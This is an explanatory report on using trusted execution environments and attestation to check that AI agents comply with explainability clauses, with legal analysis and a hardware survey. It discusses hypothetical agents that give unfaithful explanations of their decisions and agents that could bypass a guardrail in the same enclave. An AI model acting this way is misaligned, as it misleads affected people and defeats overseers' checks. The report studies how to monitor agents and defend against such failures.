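# Trusted execution environments for verifying that AI agents comply with explainability clauses

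## Why an agent's explanations are hard to check from outside

An explainability clause is a term in a contract or law that requires someone to explain an AI system's decisions. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor. It can run a program out of reach of the rest of the machine and then issue a signed statement of which program ran and what it produced. Some vendors and researchers see TEEs as a way to show that a company complies with an explainability clause. How much a TEE can show depends on what the clause requires, which program runs inside the TEE, and what the AI system did before that program started.

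An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model (software trained to produce text), that calls other tools and makes or prepares decisions for someone. The operator runs the agent and owes the explanation. The relying party is whoever acts on the assurance that the operator has complied, whether a customer, an affected person, an auditor or a regulator. The operator can say that its agent explains every decision, but the relying party sees only the letters, policies and logs that the operator chooses to show.

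### A refused loan

Take an invented lender. Its agent is a language model that reads an application, calls a scoring model (a smaller statistical model that turns income, debts and payment history into a number) and writes the letter to the applicant. The agent refuses applicant A and writes that debt payments take 46% of A's income against a limit of 40%. The lender has signed a clause with four parts:

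- (a) every refusal carries an explanation;
- (b) the lender sends it within 24 hours;
- (c) it names the factor that weighed most;
- (d) it truly states how the agent came to the decision.

Applicant A can confirm that the letter arrived the next morning and that the payslips and loan statements give a debt ratio of 46%. But A cannot see whether other refused applicants got letters, and cannot inspect the scoring model. Suppose the scoring model took off the most points for a recent change of address, and the language model cited the debt ratio because refusal letters usually cite one. The explanation would then be false even though every figure in the letter was correct.

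Operators have reasons to refuse the obvious remedy of opening their systems to inspection. *ExpProof* (2025) names confidentiality, for commercial and legal reasons, as a major barrier to using explanations where the parties distrust each other. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, notes that applicants who know a scoring procedure in detail can game it by tailoring their proposals to the procedure instead of to merit. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider it unrealistic to make developers run agents openly for public audit, because the instructions that shape an agent are proprietary.

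An auditor who resubmits A's application and gets a different letter also learns little about the first one. A single run of a trained model on one input is called an inference, and two inferences on the same input may differ. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, lists the causes for commercially hosted language models: rounding differences when the hardware processes requests in batches, variation in which parts of a model handle a request, and unannounced updates by the provider. Differences can appear even at the settings meant to remove randomness.

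That leaves the operator's records. A signed log of the agent's actions is useful, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the log is accurate. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes the case in which someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter underneath the logging software, and the log stays well formed and correctly signed but no longer describes what ran. Even an accurate log may not explain a decision. People in the EU have had a right to an explanation of some high-risk AI decisions since 2 August 2026, but according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a provider can keep all the logs needed for the AI Act's monitoring purposes and still be unable to tell which tool call or model step determined a contested decision. So an honest lender might not know why its agent refused A.

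### What a TEE adds

Attestation uses two older tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value that a fixed formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. A digital signature ties a message to a secret key. Only the holder of the key can make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

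*Trusted execution environments*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, defines a TEE as a secure area inside a device's central processor that runs code in isolation from the rest of the system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a common method of isolation, in which the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. This is meant to protect the data even if the operating system is compromised. A single protected program or virtual machine is called an enclave.

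Remote attestation lets a remote party learn what is running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, a public program *f* takes an input *x* and, if needed, a secret input *s*, and produces a result *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). When *f* loads, the TEE records a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program. After running, *f* computes a commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests an attestation report from the platform. The platform signs *m* and *d* together with a key that traces back to the chip maker or the cloud provider. The verifier, a person or service acting for the relying party, then checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published program, and recomputes *d* from the *x* and *r* it holds.

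For the lender, *f* would be a clause check, a program that tests whether a decision and its explanation meet the machine-checkable parts of the clause. The input *x* would be A's application, the refusal and the letter. The scoring model could be the secret *s*, and *r* would be a pass or a fail. The scheme is attractive because A's verifier could confirm the result without seeing the scoring model.

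The commitment *d* is needed because remote attestation in its basic form certifies only what software is on a device. As *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) stresses, it gives no guarantee about what the device then computes. Without *d*, the lender could show A a genuine report for the right program and attach it to any letter.

### The claim that attestation delivers explainability

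The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, has published the broadest case for this approach. In *Verified Confidential Computing*, a post on the Consortium's blog, Kimmich (2025) argues that security and explainability have traditionally conflicted, because secure systems are opaque and opening them exposes data and models. Attested computing is supposed to reconcile the two by keeping computation inside the TEE while giving outsiders tamper-proof logs of inputs, outputs and the state of the environment. In one example, a bank could give regulators evidence of fairness and transparency in its lending without exposing customer data. Kimmich concludes that trust in AI becomes "not just an aspiration, but a guarantee". A later Consortium post on AI agents offers "technical guarantees rather than mere contractual assurances", though the guarantee there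 is that the correct, unmodified agent code is running.

Morrison (2025), who spent 17 years as a US healthcare regulator before joining the vendor EQTY Lab, recalls in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* that companies submitted test reports as PDFs or even screenshots. A signed record that ties a result to a known program is better evidence than a screenshot.

In Kimmich's account, explainability comes from "transparent logging and auditable records", but a record that a computation took place does not explain its result. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good governance, from outcome-based ones, which clarify the result of a specific decision in plain language. Attested logs provide process-based evidence, but parts (c) and (d) of the lender's clause concern the outcome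 for A.

Vendors have made a similar promise about data protection, suggesting that TEEs enable compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Singh, Cobbe and colleagues examined these claims in *Enclaves in the Clouds* and concluded that, despite the marketing, TEEs may help with some obligations but do not ensure compliance.

### What researchers have built so far

No published system seems to attest compliance with an explainability clause. The closest is *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), which runs an agent inside TEEs together with a monitor that compares each proposed action with a list of permitted ones, blocks mismatches and records every verdict in a chain of hashes. A single attestation report covers the whole chain. KNOX also checks compliance with GDPR and HIPAA (the US health-privacy law). It reduces each disclosure of data to five elements (sender,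 recipient, subject, type of information, and the principle under which the data move), and a second language model judges whether the law permits the disclosure. Duddu and colleagues measure that model's accuracy by experiment and do not claim to prove it. Such a system could help the lender show that the agent did not pass A's bank records to a marketing firm, but it does not test whether A's letter gives the real reason.

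Bicakci's design for grant agencies is closer in structure to the loan case. A language model scores a proposal and writes justifications, and the TEE signs a bundle that links the original submission, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the model and scoring rubric, and the output. An applicant who appeals could use the bundle to show that the declared model processed the unaltered proposal. Bicakci notes that this does not certify that the decision was good. Signing a justification also does not test whether it had anything to do with the score.

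Other work covers neighbouring ground:

- *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job.
- Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, mention that a signed record of an inference could show that an explanation derives from that same inference, but the attestation they define for an inference binds only the input, the model and the output.
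- *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) has an automatic check that fails a decision record with no explanation attached, much like part (a) of the clause, and uses no enclave.
- Kadaboina's records, also without a TEE, let an auditor re-check the stated reasons for a credit refusal against their sources.

The idea of attesting an explainability clause draws on three lines of work: attested guardrails, attested audits and verifiable explanations. Attested guardrails, such as the system of Jin and colleagues, show that a safety filter ran on an agent's answer. For attested audits, *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran standard benchmarks inside enclaves so that outsiders could trust the scores without seeing the model or the data. For verifiable explanations, *ExpProof* uses zero-knowledge proofs, which demonstrate a statement without revealing the secrets behind it, to show that a fixed algorithm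 computed an explanation correctly from a hidden model. These techniques have not yet been combined into a finished tool, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still lists remote attestation of the AI components that bear on compliance as an open problem.

### From a valid report to a compliant agent

Suppose that someone builds the assembly anyway, and that A's verifier receives a report with a good signature, the right measurement and a matching commitment. The report is valid. To conclude that the agent complied with the clause, the verifier needs five further premises:

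1. The program tests what the clause requires.
2. The hardware's protection held.
3. The program is sound, and nothing inside the enclave can bypass it.
4. The stated model ran, and every relevant decision went through the check with true inputs.
5. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly states what produced the decision.

A program that checks compliance may test only part of what a clause requires, which is easy to overlook because a pass seems to cover the whole clause. For example, a check for a non-empty explanation field would pass a letter reading "you did not meet our criteria". A TEE does not prevent this because, as *AI Identity* (2026) observes, it will faithfully execute whatever code it receives.

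Trusting the hardware raises a different problem because the operator may own the machine. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that need physical access from KNOX's scope. This exclusion is common when the concern is a remote intruder or a cloud company's software, but it is less suitable when the concern is a lender that keeps the server on its own premises.

Software inside the enclave can also defeat the check. Jin and colleagues load the developer's private agent after the TEE has measured the public program, so the measurement does not cover the agent. They warn that an agent able to execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail. A clause check that shares an enclave with the lender's agent would face the same risk.

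The fourth premise combines several claims that can fail separately. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes adversaries who substitute a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) after the TEE has measured them, or who tamper with the routing that selects among several models. If the agent relies on a commercial model service, there may be no hardware evidence about the model at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers inference inside a TEE through its programming interface. The lender could also evade full coverage without a technical attack by sending only its well-explained refusals through the check, and each report would still be valid. Or it could give the check an income figure that A never declared.

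If the change of address weighed most in the decision, the letter to A is not faithful. A clause check that recomputes the debt ratio would still pass it, after getting 46% and comparing that with 40%. Parts (a) and (b) of the clause do not require the explanation to be faithful, since a false explanation can still arrive on time. Part (c) requires some faithfulness, and part (d) states the faithfulness requirement in contractual language.

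The auditor also needs all five premises to hold at once, and checking the signature more carefully does not make that more likely. An auditor who gives each premise a 95% chance of holding can be at most 95% confident that all five hold, and the figure could be as low as 75% if no two premises ever fail together.

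## What explainability clauses require and what a program can check

Whether a check tests what a clause requires depends first on the clause's wording. The lender's clause divides neatly into four parts, but published clauses and statutes are looser. They use words such as "clear", "meaningful" and "sufficiently transparent". Some require a supplier to help someone else explain, and several apply only after a request.

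### Two published contract clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include an optional article 14 on explaining individual decisions. The Commission wrote the clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems. According to the disclaimer, they are a working document and do not reflect an official position. Wall notes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the law does not require their use, but he sees them becoming a source of good practice for private contracts too.

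Article 14 has three paragraphs, and the parties can adopt or drop each one:

- **14.1** obliges the supplier, at the public body's first request, to help it explain, in a "clear and meaningful" way, what part the AI system played in reaching a decision. The explanation should give any affected person insight into the main elements of the decision.
- **14.2** obliges the supplier to hand over all the information needed to explain how the system arrived at a given output, and to give the people affected a chance to verify how it did so. The public body may disclose this information as far as it must to inform those people.
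- **14.3** extends both duties to the source code, the technical specifications, the data sets and their origin, the development method, the reasons for choosing the model and its parameters, and information on performance.

Paragraph 14.2 comes closest to what a TEE offers. An attestation report could show a refused applicant that the declared program processed her file, which is part of verifying an output. It would not show her how the program reached its result. A supplier with secret code therefore has a reason to strike out 14.3 and offer attestation under 14.2 instead. A public body that agrees gives up its means of finding out what the attested program does.

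The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, has published model clauses for commercial AI contracts. *More model contractual AI clauses* (Sanchez-Graells) reproduces the explainability clause, C1.15, which appears only in the version that favours customers. The supplier must make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for the customer to understand and use it appropriately. On request, it must also supply information that lets the customer understand "the logic behind an individual output" (C1.15.1) and "which features contributed most to the output of the AI System" (C1.15.2). Each duty applies "in accordance with Good Industry Practice".

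Sanchez-Graells objects that "Good Industry Practice" leaves the content of the duty open. The contract has to define the term, and the Society admits in its drafting notes that such standards are hard to apply in a developing industry. A supplier could accept the customer-friendly clause and then make it ineffective through a weak definition. C1.15 also omits counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the result to change, and it does not specify whether an explanation constructed after the event is acceptable.

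A programmer has to settle these points. If the contract has no usable definition of Good Industry Practice, whoever writes the clause check has to choose one, and the TEE attests the result just as it would if both parties had agreed to that definition. Even the phrase about features that "contributed most" can be read in two ways, each requiring a different program. Sanchez-Graells reads it as requiring a model-level explanation, one about what matters across the system's outputs in general. The debt ratio may well matter most across all of the lender's applicants, even though the change of address mattered most for applicant A. A's letter would then pass a program written for the model-level reading but fail one that looked only at A's decision.

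### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider develops a high-risk system and the deployer, here the lender, uses it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions that describe, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A program can test whether a log exists and covers specified events, but it has no comparable test for whether a system is "transparent enough". Neither article entitles A to an explanation.

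Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as worded on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful" explanations from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

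Annex III includes assessments of people's creditworthiness. The lender could not easily avoid it by splitting up its system, because the Commission's draft guidelines assess connected and agentic systems as a whole, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). Adding a clerk would not help either, because human involvement does not remove high-risk status. Article 86 would also require an account of the agent's role, such as whether it decided or only recommended, which is missing from all four parts of the lender's clause.

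The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, sets two new application dates for Articles 12 and 13 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The date for Article 86 comes from the Act's general rule (Future of Life Institute, *Article 113*).

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 13, for Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
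| Articles 12 and 13, for AI in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12 and 13. It did not postpone Article 86 itself, which belongs to Chapter IX and keeps the Act's general starting date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, also describes the general date as unchanged.

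The postponement may still have left Article 86 with little to apply to. Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no system is yet "high-risk" for the purposes of Article 86. Under the amended Article 111(2), when a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new date for Chapter III, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86, and a private lender that never significantly changes its 2026 system might never owe A an explanation under the Act. A court could reject both arguments, but for now it is unclear what a contract requires if it asks only for "compliance with Article 86".

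The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) is also relevant to who will define the duties. Its recitals list the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standardisation work that the regulation describes concerns Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, so it may eventually make the duties in Articles 12 and 13 specific enough to test. It does not extend to Article 86, so courts and regulators will have to decide what "clear and meaningful" means there. Sanchez-Graells has a similar concern about who defines the duties in AI contracts, and wants binding external requirements because the parties' own definitions favour whoever has more bargaining power.

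### The right to "meaningful information" under the GDPR

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR provides something close to it for fully automated decisions. According to an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, shortly before the AI Act's adoption, the new right's added value is questionable if one accepts that the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but it could still be useful. One difference is that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part.

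GDPR Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach that result. Neither handing over a complex formula nor describing every step in detail would satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

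The requirements in this ruling call for different tests. "Actually applied" is a requirement of faithfulness, and whether an explanation is "intelligible" depends on the reader. The comparison the Court suggested is much easier to automate. Suppose the letter to A includes the claim that a debt ratio of 39% would have led to approval. A clause check with access to the scoring model can change the ratio from 46% to 39%, leave everything else alone, rerun the model and see whether the score passes. A passing score confirms the claim about the scoring model, but the language model that reads the score could still have refused A for another reason.

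The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Omnibus. Those amendments were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) appeared.

### Trade secrets and confidential checking

In the Austrian case, the company also wanted to keep its scoring method secret. The Court held that a company claiming trade secret protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the competent court, which balances the interests in the individual case and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake.

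A clause check that hides the scoring model from A's verifier appeals to companies in that position. Liu and Green (2025), in *zk-agreements*, a protocol for confidential contracts, add that an agreement's terms may be as sensitive as the data. They worry that firms make a contract's commercial terms public when they automate it on a public blockchain.

An attestation report would not replace the procedure that the Court laid down, because an authority that has to weigh a trade secret against a person's right needs the information itself, which a "pass" does not contain. A TEE might help later, if the authority decides that A should not see the model but wants to run its own test program on it.

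Premise 1 allows the model to be secret, but not the clause check. If A's verifier cannot read the program, a matching measurement proves only that some fixed program ran. The program must therefore be public, or someone the relying party trusts must inspect it and publish its measurement.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is the most concrete of these texts. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. A statement of reasons must indicate the principal ones, and citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

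The regulation's official commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because its connection with creditworthiness looks odd. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" can be enough.

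The commentary even gives methods for finding the principal reasons in a points-based scoring system. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use another method that produces substantially similar results. With invented numbers for A, the choice of method changes the answer:

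| Factor | Maximum points | A's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 50 | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Time at address | 30 | 5 | 15 | 24 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, A is 15 points short on debt and 10 short on address, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, A is 8 short on debt and 19 short on address, so address is the main reason. Compared with the maximum score, A lost 20 points on debt and 25 on address, so address is again the main reason. Part (c) of the lending clause requires the explanation to name "the factor that weighed most", which has no single correct answer until the parties choose a comparison. A lender that chooses the comparison after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the reason given in its letter.

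### Which requirements a program can test

These clauses and laws combine seven kinds of requirement. A deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, can fully test some of them. Others need a person or a judging model, which is a language model that assesses text and makes errors.

| Requirement | What a deterministic program can test | What needs a judging model or a person | Lending clause |
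|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation exists | Whether each refusal in the records has an explanation attached | Whether the text explains anything | (a) |
| It is on time | Whether the recorded times fall within the limit | Disputed deliveries | (b) |
| It has the required form | Fields, language, number of reasons, use of an approved list | Whether the wording is plain | None |
| It comes from a named method | Whether rerunning the method gives the same result, once the contract fixes the version, settings and reference data | Whether the method suits the purpose | None |
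| It names the right factors | Whether the stated factor ranks highest under an agreed formula | Matching free text to a factor; choosing the formula | (c) |
| It is faithful | Claims about a scoring formula that the program can run | Claims about why a language model decided, which need experiments and judgement | (d) |
| It is meaningful to its reader | Only rough substitutes, such as sentence length | Whether this person could understand the explanation and act on it | None |

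A program can readily check parts (a) and (b). For part (c), the parties need to agree on a formula and include a reason code in the letter so that the program doesn't have to interpret prose. Even then, the program ranks the factors in the scoring model, while the clause concerns the whole agent's decision. A deterministic program mostly can't check part (d) when a language model contributed to the decision, and later tests of faithfulness only partly make up for this.

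The table also shows how a check can test less than its clause requires. The easiest requirements to code are that an explanation exists, arrives on time and has the right form, and a supplier that wants many passes will start with those. Meeting those three is not sufficient under any of the texts above. The GDPR ruling and Regulation B both require the reasons given to be the ones the company actually used, and the European texts also require that the person be able to understand them.

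Article 86, article 14 of the model clauses and C1.15 all require an explanation on request. A program can test part (a) of the lending clause by counting letters per refusal, but to check compliance with those three texts it needs a record of requests. The operator usually keeps that record and could leave out inconvenient requests.

### Turning a clause into code

Writing a clause as a program can improve it by exposing gaps. Chaudhri (2022), in *Computable Contracts in the Financial Services Industry*, translated an automatic payment agreement for car loans into logical rules. The agreement referred to any "other due date" that the customer and the bank had agreed, and the translation revealed that the terms didn't specify where to look for such an agreement. Part (b) of the lending clause has similar gaps. It doesn't specify whether the 24 hours start with the agent's output or a clerk's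 confirmation, or whether they end when the lender sends the letter or when A receives it.

Translating a clause into code can also introduce errors, and Chaudhri's paper appears to contain one. The agreement moves a payment due on the 29th to the last day of the month if the month has no 29th. The sample rule moves it whenever the last day of the month is not the 29th. Taken literally, the rule gives the right date in February and the wrong one in every other month, so a payment due on 29 January would move to 31 January. An enclave would run this rule as written and sign the result. The mistake is in a published paper, in three lines of code for a simple clause, which suggests that reviewers should test clause checks on worked cases instead of just reading them.

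Liu and Green describe the most complete route from legal text to a TEE. They define a computable contract as the legal text *T*, the executable logic *L*, a data model *D*, and an environment *E* that connects events in the world to states of the contract. They use two tools from the Accord Project, an open-source initiative for machine-readable contracts. Concerto defines the data model, which includes items such as a buyer, a seller and a price, and Ergo expresses the logic. In their simplest example, the goods cost $10 and delivery costs $2. Once the buyer accepts the delivery, the Ergo code checks that both amounts are in the same currency, adds them and issues an obligation to pay $12.

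Buyer and seller then sign a hash of the compiled contract. An evaluator collects data about what happened, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and sends them into a TEE with the signed contract. The code there computes a compliance ratio:

*ratio* = Eval(*signed contract*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

A zero-knowledge proof connects the ratio to the contract without revealing the contract's terms. If the contract is worth *v*, the seller automatically receives *v* × *ratio* and the buyer gets back *v* × (1 − *ratio*).

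Liu and Green argue that the protocol gives the correct evaluation, with overwhelming probability, if at least one party is honest and the TEE works. Their threat model excludes physical tampering. Their argument starts from the compiled contract, so it does not show that the logic *L* means the same as the text *T*. Someone who knows both the law and the code still has to compare *L* with *T*.

In their longer example, a rental deposit, the landlord promises to document the property's condition honestly, which is hard to express in code. The data model stores only a hash of the inspection report, the tenant's decision to approve or dispute it, and an arbitrator's signed ruling if there is a dispute. The program leaves it to people to judge whether the flat is damaged, records who made the judgment, and pays accordingly. A lending clause could treat "meaningful" in the same way, with a field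 for a reviewer's signed verdict. The attestation report would then show that the reviewer approved the letter, and A could find out who the reviewer was.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more general solution, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which pairs a natural-language clause with a deterministic one that need not mean the same thing. They criticise the usual approach, in which code must restate the meaning of the text, because standards such as reasonableness don't reduce to rules. In their example, the natural-language clause requires an agent to act "as a good agent". The paired rule requires it to contact its controller five times in every 24 hours for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

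The procedure has safeguards that a clause check could adopt:

1. The drafter describes in plain words what the software should enforce.
2. A drafting tool proposes deterministic clauses from a library.
3. The parties or their lawyers review each proposal, and the signed contract fixes the ones they approve.
4. When the agent acts, a rule engine applies the approved clauses. Anyone with the same clause and input can repeat the evaluation.
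5. If the parties want the open standard assessed as well, a named evaluator (a person, a specified model or a combination) compares the act with the text. A doubtful case goes to a responsible person.

In a later dispute, the natural-language text prevails unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Blycha and colleagues list limit checks, expiry dates and access permissions as suitable for deterministic rules. They say other questions should stay in natural language, such as whether a judgment was reasonable or a communication was misleading. A's complaint is that the letter was misleading. The architecture is a proposal, and its empirical validation is among the paper's open questions.

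Blycha and colleagues also observe that a legal record must show when a provision applied to the act and which version of it was in force at the time of the evaluation. For example, a clause check compiled in June 2026 with the timetable from before the 2026 Omnibus would apply Articles 12 and 13 to a credit system sixteen months too early. Since a measurement identifies one exact program, the verifier needs a list that matches each measurement to the version of the contract and the law that the program implements.

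### A letter that passes and still breaches the clause

Suppose the lender's contract borrows the words "clear and meaningful explanation" from the EU model clauses. The parties pair them with four approved rules:

1. The letter goes out within 24 hours.
2. It gives between one and four reasons from an agreed list.
3. The main reason is the factor on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants.
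4. The letter states a change that would have reversed the decision, and rerunning the scoring model with that change produces a pass.

Applicant B has never missed a payment, but her credit file contains a default that belongs to another person with the same name. The lender rejects her application and writes to her the next morning: "Main reason: default on a credit account. Without this default we would have approved your application."

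The letter passes every rule. The default took the most points off B's score, and the scoring model approves her without it. If the agent follows the score, the explanation is also faithful. But B can't use it, because the letter identifies neither the account nor the source of the record, so she can't tell that the debt belongs to someone else or know where to dispute it. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* describes an Article 86 explanation as a foundation for exercising one's rights, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the consumer organisation BEUC, says it must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard the lender has breached the clause. The same letter might well satisfy Regulation B, which requires the specific reason but not an explanation of how the lender arrived at it.

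Under AULA's default, the pass would stand and the letter would go out, but a person or court could later find a breach from the text. With an evaluator in place, a reviewer who asked whether B could check the stated reason might stop the letter. The parties could also add a fifth rule that the letter must identify the account and the credit agency. That would fix B's case, but other letters will be useless for reasons nobody has thought to list.

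If the program outputs "Rules 1 to 4 passed, contract version 3", the statement is accurate and B can still complain about the rest of the clause. If the enclave signs "compliant" instead, the lender can show B a valid attestation report for a claim that the program never tested.

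## How SGX, SEV and TrustZone isolate code

A signed pass means little if the operator could change the clause check while it ran. The lender administers the computer, and an administrator normally controls the operating system, which can read and alter every program's memory. Many servers also run a hypervisor, a program that divides the hardware among several virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system). The hypervisor can normally read and alter all of their memory.

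A TEE has to take these powers away from whoever runs the machine. A's verifier must still trust all the hardware, firmware and software that has to behave correctly for the attestation report to be reliable. This is called the trusted computing base, and SGX, SEV and TrustZone differ mainly in how much software it includes.

### Intel SGX: part of one program

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. A developer using SGX divides an application into an ordinary part and an enclave. The lender's enclave would hold the rules and perhaps the scoring model, and the ordinary part would fetch files and send messages.

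1. The operating system loads the enclave's code into a reserved region of memory, and the processor computes the measurement as it loads.
2. The processor keeps this region encrypted and blocks all other code from reading it, including the operating system and the hypervisor.
3. The ordinary part calls the enclave and passes in A's application and letter.
4. When the enclave needs a file or a network connection, the processor saves the enclave's state and hands control to the operating system, which does the work and returns the result.

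The verifier has to trust Intel's processor, its firmware, and the code in the enclave. It doesn't have to trust the operating system with the enclave's memory, but the operating system still supplies every file the enclave reads. The enclave can compare a file with a known hash or verify its signature, but an unsigned income figure could be false.

Most existing programs aren't split into a part that runs inside the enclave and a part that runs outside it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) therefore used Gramine, an open-source layer that runs inside the enclave with an unmodified program and handles the program's requests to the operating system. This avoids rewriting the program but adds Gramine to the trusted computing base. Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop chips with the 11th Core generation and kept it in its Xeon server processors.

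### AMD SEV: a whole virtual machine

AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016. Each virtual machine gets its own encryption key, which the hardware stores where software can't read it, according to AMD's white paper on the later SEV-SNP version (2020). A hypervisor that reads the machine's memory gets encrypted bytes. SEV-ES followed in 2017 and also encrypts the processor's registers, which hold the values in current use, whenever control passes to the hypervisor.

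Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose the clause check counts refusals that went out without a letter. While the count is 0, the hypervisor copies the encrypted page of memory that contains it. When the count reaches 3, the hypervisor writes the old page back to the same place. The processor decrypts it normally, and the check reports no missing letters. AMD calls this a replay attack, and the lender can carry it out without the encryption key.

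SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) is designed to stop the hypervisor from replaying old memory contents. When a virtual machine reads a private page, it must get the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor keeps a table that records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page that virtual machines may use, and it blocks replay by letting only the owner write to a page. The hypervisor might instead redirect one of the machine's addresses to a different page, so the virtual machine validates each of its pages once, usually at start-up. A substituted page has not been validated, so accessing it causes an exception, and the machine can shut down.

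AMD also changed its assumptions about the attacker. SEV and SEV-ES assume a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one that has bugs but is not malicious. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor, the host's BIOS, device drivers and attached devices as potentially malicious. A lender that wants a false pass is malicious in this sense, so A's verifier should accept only SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP requires a third-generation EPYC server processor (2021) or a later one, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*.

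The verifier still has to trust AMD's chip, a separate security processor on it, and everything inside the virtual machine, including a full operating system. If the lender's image contains a remote login account, an administrator can log in and change the clause check, and SEV-SNP will protect the altered version from outsiders. AMD also excludes live tampering with the memory bus from the attacks SEV-SNP is designed to stop, and it describes the protections as design goals that it does not guarantee.

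SEV-SNP has an optional feature that divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels. Software at the highest level decides which memory pages the lower levels may read, write or execute. Jin and colleagues warned that an agent might bypass a guardrail in the same enclave. To make that harder, the lender could run the clause check at the highest level and the agent at the lowest.

### ARM TrustZone: two worlds on one device

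TrustZone divides a device's processor and memory into a normal world, which runs an ordinary operating system and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system with a few services. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) describes how an app uses one of these services:

1. The app writes a request into memory that both worlds can read.
2. A driver asks the processor to switch worlds. Every switch passes through the secure monitor, a piece of software that saves one world's register values and restores the other's.
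3. The trusted operating system starts the service, which could be a clause check.
4. The service reads the request and returns its answer.

In TrustZone, software in the normal world can't access secure memory, but the secure world can access all memory. Other normal-world software could change a request before the secure-world service reads it, so Arm advises developers to treat anything from the normal world as possibly malicious.

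The secure world relies on a chain of checks at start-up. The processor first runs code from read-only memory on the chip. That code verifies the next stage before loading it, and each stage does the same up to the trusted operating system. The verifier has to trust the hardware, this start-up code, the secure monitor, the trusted operating system and the service itself. Much of that comes from the device maker. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) excludes physical attacks on memory confidentiality from its threat model because TrustZone does not encrypt memory.

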